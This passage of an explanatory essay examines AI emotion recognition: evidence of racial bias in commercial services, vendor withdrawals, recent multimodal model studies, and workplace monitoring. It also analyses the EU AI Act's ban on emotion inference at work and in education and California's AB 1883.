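Critics also object that the products' errors affect some groups more than others. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Rhue's summary in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, compares two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward,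 who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same smile score but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13%.

With Face++, the gap remained at every level of smiling, while with Microsoft's service it was largest for ambiguous expressions and shrank as the smile widened. Nobody asked the players what they felt, so the study can't show whose scores were wrong, but a large difference in anger scores between groups of men with matching smiles still needs an explanation. Men with matching smiles may differ in other parts of their expressions, such as the position of the brows.

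Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in models trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB. Among faces that the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, the share that were smiling was 23% for people whom observers had classed as white, 33% for Black people and 38% for Southeast Asian people. The exact gaps are less certain than Rhue's matched ones because the comparison depends on each group having smiled equally often in the test photographs.

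The remaining objection is that reading people's feelings is intrusive even when the reading is correct. The ICO considered emotion analysis far riskier than using a face to confirm someone's identity, partly because it can collect subconscious reactions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, cites a 2019 survey in which only 4% of UK respondents approved of analysing job candidates' faces for mood and personality. Greater accuracy would answer the first objection and perhaps the second, but it would make this one more serious, because an accurate system could expose the nervousness a job applicant is trying to hide.

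### What Microsoft and HireVue withdrew

Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using it. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gave reasons close to the critics' own: privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the inability to generalise the link between facial expressions and emotions across uses, regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept the capability for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

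HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, gave a different reason for dropping facial analysis. It had used candidates' faces to help assess traits such as "emotional intelligence", and the privacy group EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis from new assessments early in 2020 (HireVue, 2021). It said software had become better at analysing language, so faces no longer added much to its predictions. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry and said that facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern".

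Both reasons may be true, since a company can easily drop a feature that adds little when it attracts complaints. HireVue's finding is mild evidence against the value of facial analysis in hiring, although it concerns predictions about candidates, not their emotions. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still analysed applicants' intonation.

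### How far the defences go

A vendor can reply that its product measures expressions and leaves their meaning to the customer. This answers the first objection well if the product reports "lowered brows", but not if it reports "anger", which is already an inference about what the expression means. The reply also doesn't address unequal errors, since Rhue's comparison concerned how software scored expressions. Microsoft evidently didn't think the reply was enough, because it withdrew its smile detector along with the emotion scores.

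The more promising defence is that newer products combine the face with voice, words and context, which both Barrett's team and Cowen's thought worth studying. Vendors would still have to test these products against evidence of what people felt, and show that they work equally well for different groups. The products also have to record more about each person, which makes them more intrusive.

Some companies argue that software should be compared with people, who are also biased. In 2019 a HireVue spokeswoman told Reuters that the company's technology helped remove "very significant human bias" from hiring, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. The comparison is fair, but it needs data on how interviewers and software judge the same candidates. HireVue published an outside audit with favourable findings on bias, but it covered only one assessment for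 early-career applicants. Rhue's results also suggest that software can reproduce human prejudice, and one product can apply it to far more applicants than one interviewer sees.

### General-purpose models, 2025 and 2026

Withdrawing a dedicated emotion service matters less than it did in 2022. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from small models built for emotion recognition to large general-purpose ones. A user can now give a model a recording and ask in ordinary language what emotion the speaker shows. This requires no specialised training data or hardware, according to *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025).

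Studies of how well AI models recognize facial emotion have had mixed results. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that exceed expert agreement on facial emotion seem to fall short of it when researchers rely only on their written answers. *Chehre* (2026) found low accuracy overall on 2,111 videos of facial expressions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing best. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra a series of still frames and turned its reasoning off, so the test probably understates what that model can do.

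Other researchers have worked on combining face, voice and words. *EmoMM* (2026) tests models on clips where these conflict or one is missing. *MELT* (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, and found that models trained on the new labels performed better on other collections of emotional speech.

In none of these papers did the true answer come from the person on screen:

| Paper | Material | What counted as the true answer |
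|---|---|---|
| *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* | Faces, drawing on a benchmark of synthetic ones | Experts' labels |
| *Chehre* | Videos of expressions prompted by emojis | Labels chosen by viewers |
| *EmoMM* | Video clips with sound and transcripts | Annotators' ratings of each channel as negative, neutral or positive |
| *MELT* | Acted television scenes | GPT-4o's labels |

A model that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other is very good at predicting what experts will say about a face. That is enough for some purposes, such as describing a photograph to a blind person, but it isn't evidence that the model can detect feelings. A synthetic face, like the Mona Lisa, has no feelings to detect. *MELT* is even further removed from real feelings, because an AI system labeled emotions that actors were performing.

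Even the labels used to test emotion recognition systems may be unreliable. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which covers emotion in images, cites research suggesting that people may prefer large models' answers to a dataset's official labels.

Systems that analyze text have a related problem. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes an analysis of 351,734 accounts of relationships, which tested whether more complex stories were also more emotional. The correlation was −0.06 when positive and negative sentences could cancel out, but rose to as much as 0.22 when he kept the emotional strength of each sentence. Both correlations are small, but the choice of measure matters for an employer scanning messages, because an employee who loves her team and hates her manager could be scored as neutral.

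### Emotion monitoring at work in 2026

Employers already collect much of the data that emotion recognition requires. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that they can track the tone and pitch of conversations with customers. It also describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King headsets that checks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Patty's results are much easier to verify than emotion readings, because a recording shows whether a cashier said "thank you" but not whether she felt friendly.

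The same distinction applies to truck cameras that look for tired or distracted drivers, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) describes. Researchers can test a fatigue detector against lapses in driving, and the safety benefit is plain. Monitoring office workers' moods is harder to test, and its benefit is less clear. Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on how people feel at work, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), but patents don't show that such products are in use.

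Software that analyses emotion and intent in workplace chat is also available. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger of the survey company Qualtrics argues that secrecy is what turns listening to employees into monitoring them. Openness helps, but employees who know about the software may still be unable to refuse it. InternetUA reports that about 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey opposed emotion recognition at work. It also quotes the psychologist Tara Behrend's warning that constant observation can increase anxiety and burnout. Workers may start controlling their expressions to get favourable readings, which would tire them and make those expressions a worse guide to how they feel.

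## The European Union's ban at work and in education, and California's law

Since February 2, 2025, it has been illegal in the European Union to sell or use AI that infers the emotions of workers or students from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). European lawmakers gave the weakness of the science as one of their reasons for it. In September 2026, California adopted a shorter law on emotion recognition at work, which contains no scientific argument.

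### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its proposal banned a few uses of AI, but not emotion recognition. It allowed other uses, called high-risk, if they met certain requirements. The high-risk uses included AI polygraphs for the police.

Objections came that June from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban in all settings, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. They also wanted to ban AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example.

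According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed its negotiating position on June 14, 2023, and reached a compromise that December with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final text bans emotion inference only at work and in education and regulates it elsewhere, which is much narrower than the data protection bodies had wanted.

### The reasons for the ban

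EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain their reasons. Recital 44 explains this ban. Lawmakers had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of AI that identifies or infers emotions, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. They named three main shortcomings: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

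Barrett and her co-authors had listed the same three shortcomings in their 2019 review. The recital doesn't cite the review, so the link is an inference from the wording, though lawmakers are unlikely to have chosen the same three terms by chance. The European Commission did cite the review in a footnote to its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), but the Act had already passed, so the footnote can't show what the Act's drafters had read. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary, also treats the recital as echoing scholars' criticism.

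The recital leaves out the review's fourth criterion, validity, which is whether the person really felt the emotion. It also applies the three shortcomings more widely than the review did. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces, while the ban also covers voices, gestures and heartbeats. Their conclusion that nobody can yet identify a particular emotion from the body or brain gives lawmakers some support for looking beyond faces, but it does not cover voices.

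The recital also justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse a manager who wants to monitor her mood, and the manager may then treat her worse because of the software's output. This imbalance explains why the ban covers offices and classrooms but not shops, where faces are no easier to read. It would still be a reason for the ban if the technology became accurate.

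### What the ban covers

The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. Vendors and employers are therefore both responsible.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. It has no medical or safety purpose.

For the second condition, the Commission relies on Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses people's biometric data to work out their "emotions or intentions". Biometric data comes from the technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, including the face, voice, gait and typing rhythm. Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including all of Ekman's six except fear. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission matters little. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes obvious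 expressions such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

The European Commission interprets the third condition broadly. A workplace can be a car, a shop floor or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education it covers every level, including admissions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they contain the most detailed examples so far:

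| Subject | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | An employer's software infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy |
| Call centres | Software listens for anger in customers' voices | Software listens for anger in employees' voices |
| Writing | Software judges the tone of an article from its words | Software infers a worker's emotions from the way he types |
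| Tiredness and stress | A system warns a driver who is getting tired | An employer monitors stress levels across its staff |
| Online exams | A university tracks students' eyes to catch cheating | The same software also detects anxiety |
| Language apps | A learner chooses an app that reads emotions | A school requires students to use it |

In the smile example, the ban distinguishes between a facial configuration and the emotion behind it. This fits the science well but leaves a gap in worker protection, because the ban does not stop the broadcaster from counting smiles and reprimanding a presenter who smiles too little.

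The exclusion of written text from the ban has less support in the law. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limited the ban to such data to keep it consistent with Article 3(39) and the rules for other emotion recognition systems, and recital 44 does mention biometric data. On this interpretation, an employer may use AI to search chat messages for signs of frustration but not to analyse how hard or fast people type them. The scientific argument can justify this difference, since studies of faces show little about the reliability of text analysis, but the argument about power can't, because an employee is no freer to refuse analysis of her words than of her biometric data.

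The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results aren't shared with the human resources department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Drama students may use it for role-play on similar terms. Neither exception appears in the article, which mentions only medical and safety reasons. Both make sense if the aim is to stop employers and schools from using the readings against people, but using the technology for training doesn't make its readings more reliable.

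By contrast, the Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and software that detects burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. For example, an employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if no less intrusive method would work, but may not use the readings to judge that person's performance. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is also legal.

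The Commission also applies the bans to general-purpose AI systems, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first post in a series on the bans by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A manager who uploads a recording of a meeting and asks a chatbot which employees sounded angry would therefore probably break the law. A regulator would find this much harder to detect than a camera system that a company has bought and installed.

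### Fines, postponed rules and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal under the Act. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(3) has required anyone using such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The systems also count as high-risk, so vendors will have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and bias.

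Those high-risk requirements were also due in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date of the ban did not change. A model already on the EU market by the new date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling new units of it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible.

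National authorities have had the power to enforce the ban since August 2, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that none had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. Responsibility is also divided among regulators. Ireland's draft law, for example, would give the workplace ban to the Workplace Relations Commission and other bans to the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority. An employment body knows workplaces well but may need technical help to determine what software infers.

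Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). So at least one regulator is checking companies, but an inspection doesn't establish that a company broke the emotion recognition ban.

In the clearest case of enforcement, which predates the Act, Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later post in the same series. The case shows that European regulators can act against emotion recognition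 without the new ban, and can protect customers as well as staff.

### Is the ban too narrow, too broad or too vague?

If the evidence is too weak for judging an employee's mood, it is also too weak for judging a suspect's or a shopper's. Yet in the Commission's own example, the ban does not stop a supermarket from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that it has safeguards and doesn't track its staff. That inference has the same weakness as the one American airport officers made under SPOT, because robbers, like terrorists, are rare.

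A defender of the law could answer that other settings have their own rules and that a shopper can walk out. The first point is weaker until the high-risk requirements apply. The second holds for shops and advertising but not for police interviews, where the imbalance of power is greater than in most jobs. If lawmakers took that imbalance seriously as their second ground for the ban, they had good reason to extend the ban to the police.

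The Commission says the ban covers some products intended to help workers, including software that monitors the emotional tone of video calls to prevent conflict within a team, and tools meant to detect burnout. An employer might object that catching burnout early would be valuable if the software worked. But the medical exception allows certified devices used in treatment, and an employer can ask people how they are or reduce their workload without analysing their voices.

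The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the ban is hard to apply. Pain and tiredness produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions, and the Act doesn't distinguish emotions from moods. For instance, a driver with drooping eyelids may be tired or bored. The ban doesn't cover detecting his fatigue, but it does cover detecting his boredom unless the boredom creates a specific danger. A regulator would have to look at what the system reports and how the employer uses it, because the camera and the measurements may be identical in both cases.

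It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign supposedly detected in someone's face. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Recital 44 mentions intentions when it warns of discrimination, but its sentence setting out the ban refers only to a person's "emotional state". The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering intentions, which is reasonable but not certain to be correct. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it does, partly because it mistakenly finds no mention of intentions in recital 44.

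The think tank was also unsure whether the ban covers products that infer emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that rates speakers' moods. The Commission's exam example largely settles this, since eye-tracking software falls within the ban if a university also uses it to detect anxiety.

The definition of biometric data could cause more trouble. Under the GDPR, data counts as biometric only if it can be used to identify a particular person. The AI Act's definition leaves out that requirement, but under another of its recitals the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's definition, a system that inferred anger from a voice but couldn't identify the speaker could escape the ban. The Commission uses the wider definition, which suits the ban's purpose better because an employer usually knows whose voice it is recording.

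### California's AB 1883

California enacted its law on September 30, 2026, when the secretary of state recorded it as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

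| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Vendors and users of the AI | Private and public employers, including labour contractors |
| Who is protected | Workers, job applicants and students | Employees |
| Data covered | Biometric data, as the Commission interprets the ban | Employee data of any kind, including communications |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, and some aviation, space, military and national security work |
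| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation, plus possible punitive damages |

The biggest difference in scope is the treatment of text. California's definition of a surveillance tool includes any system that collects employees' communications, and the law doesn't limit emotion recognition to biometric data. An employer who used AI to rate the mood of staff messages would probably break the Californian law but not the European one. California also bans AI tools from collecting neural data at work unless an exception applies, whereas the EU ban applies to brain measurements only when someone uses them to infer emotions. But California's law doesn't expressly protect job applicants, and it leaves vendors free to sell the software.

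Earlier versions of the bill would also have stopped employers from inferring a worker's religion or disability, with some exceptions, and from using facial recognition to decide whom to discipline or fire. The final law covers only emotions and neural data, and employers may continue other kinds of monitoring, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

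The case for the bill was about privacy, so it doesn't depend on whether Ekman or Barrett is right. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a broader version of the bill, states that people should not have to trade their privacy for a job.

The safety exception is badly drafted. The law doesn't prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that any safety purpose makes emotion recognition legal. A worker could reply that the sentence only confirms that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. The employer's reading fits the grammar better, but it would create a large loophole because the law, unlike the Commission's guidelines, doesn't require the employer to show that the tool is necessary. The exception for aviation,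 space and defence is narrower and applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Legislators removed a clause that would have let employees sue, but the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so courts may have to decide what that means. The text also doesn't define what counts as one violation. An employer that monitored 1,000 employees could owe up to $500,000 if each employee counted as a violation, but only up to $500 if the whole system did. In the second case, only punitive damages or a court order would give a large company much reason to comply.

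The enacted text gives no start date. According to the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, California laws generally take effect on the following January 1 unless they specify another date, so the ban will probably apply from January 1, 2027.
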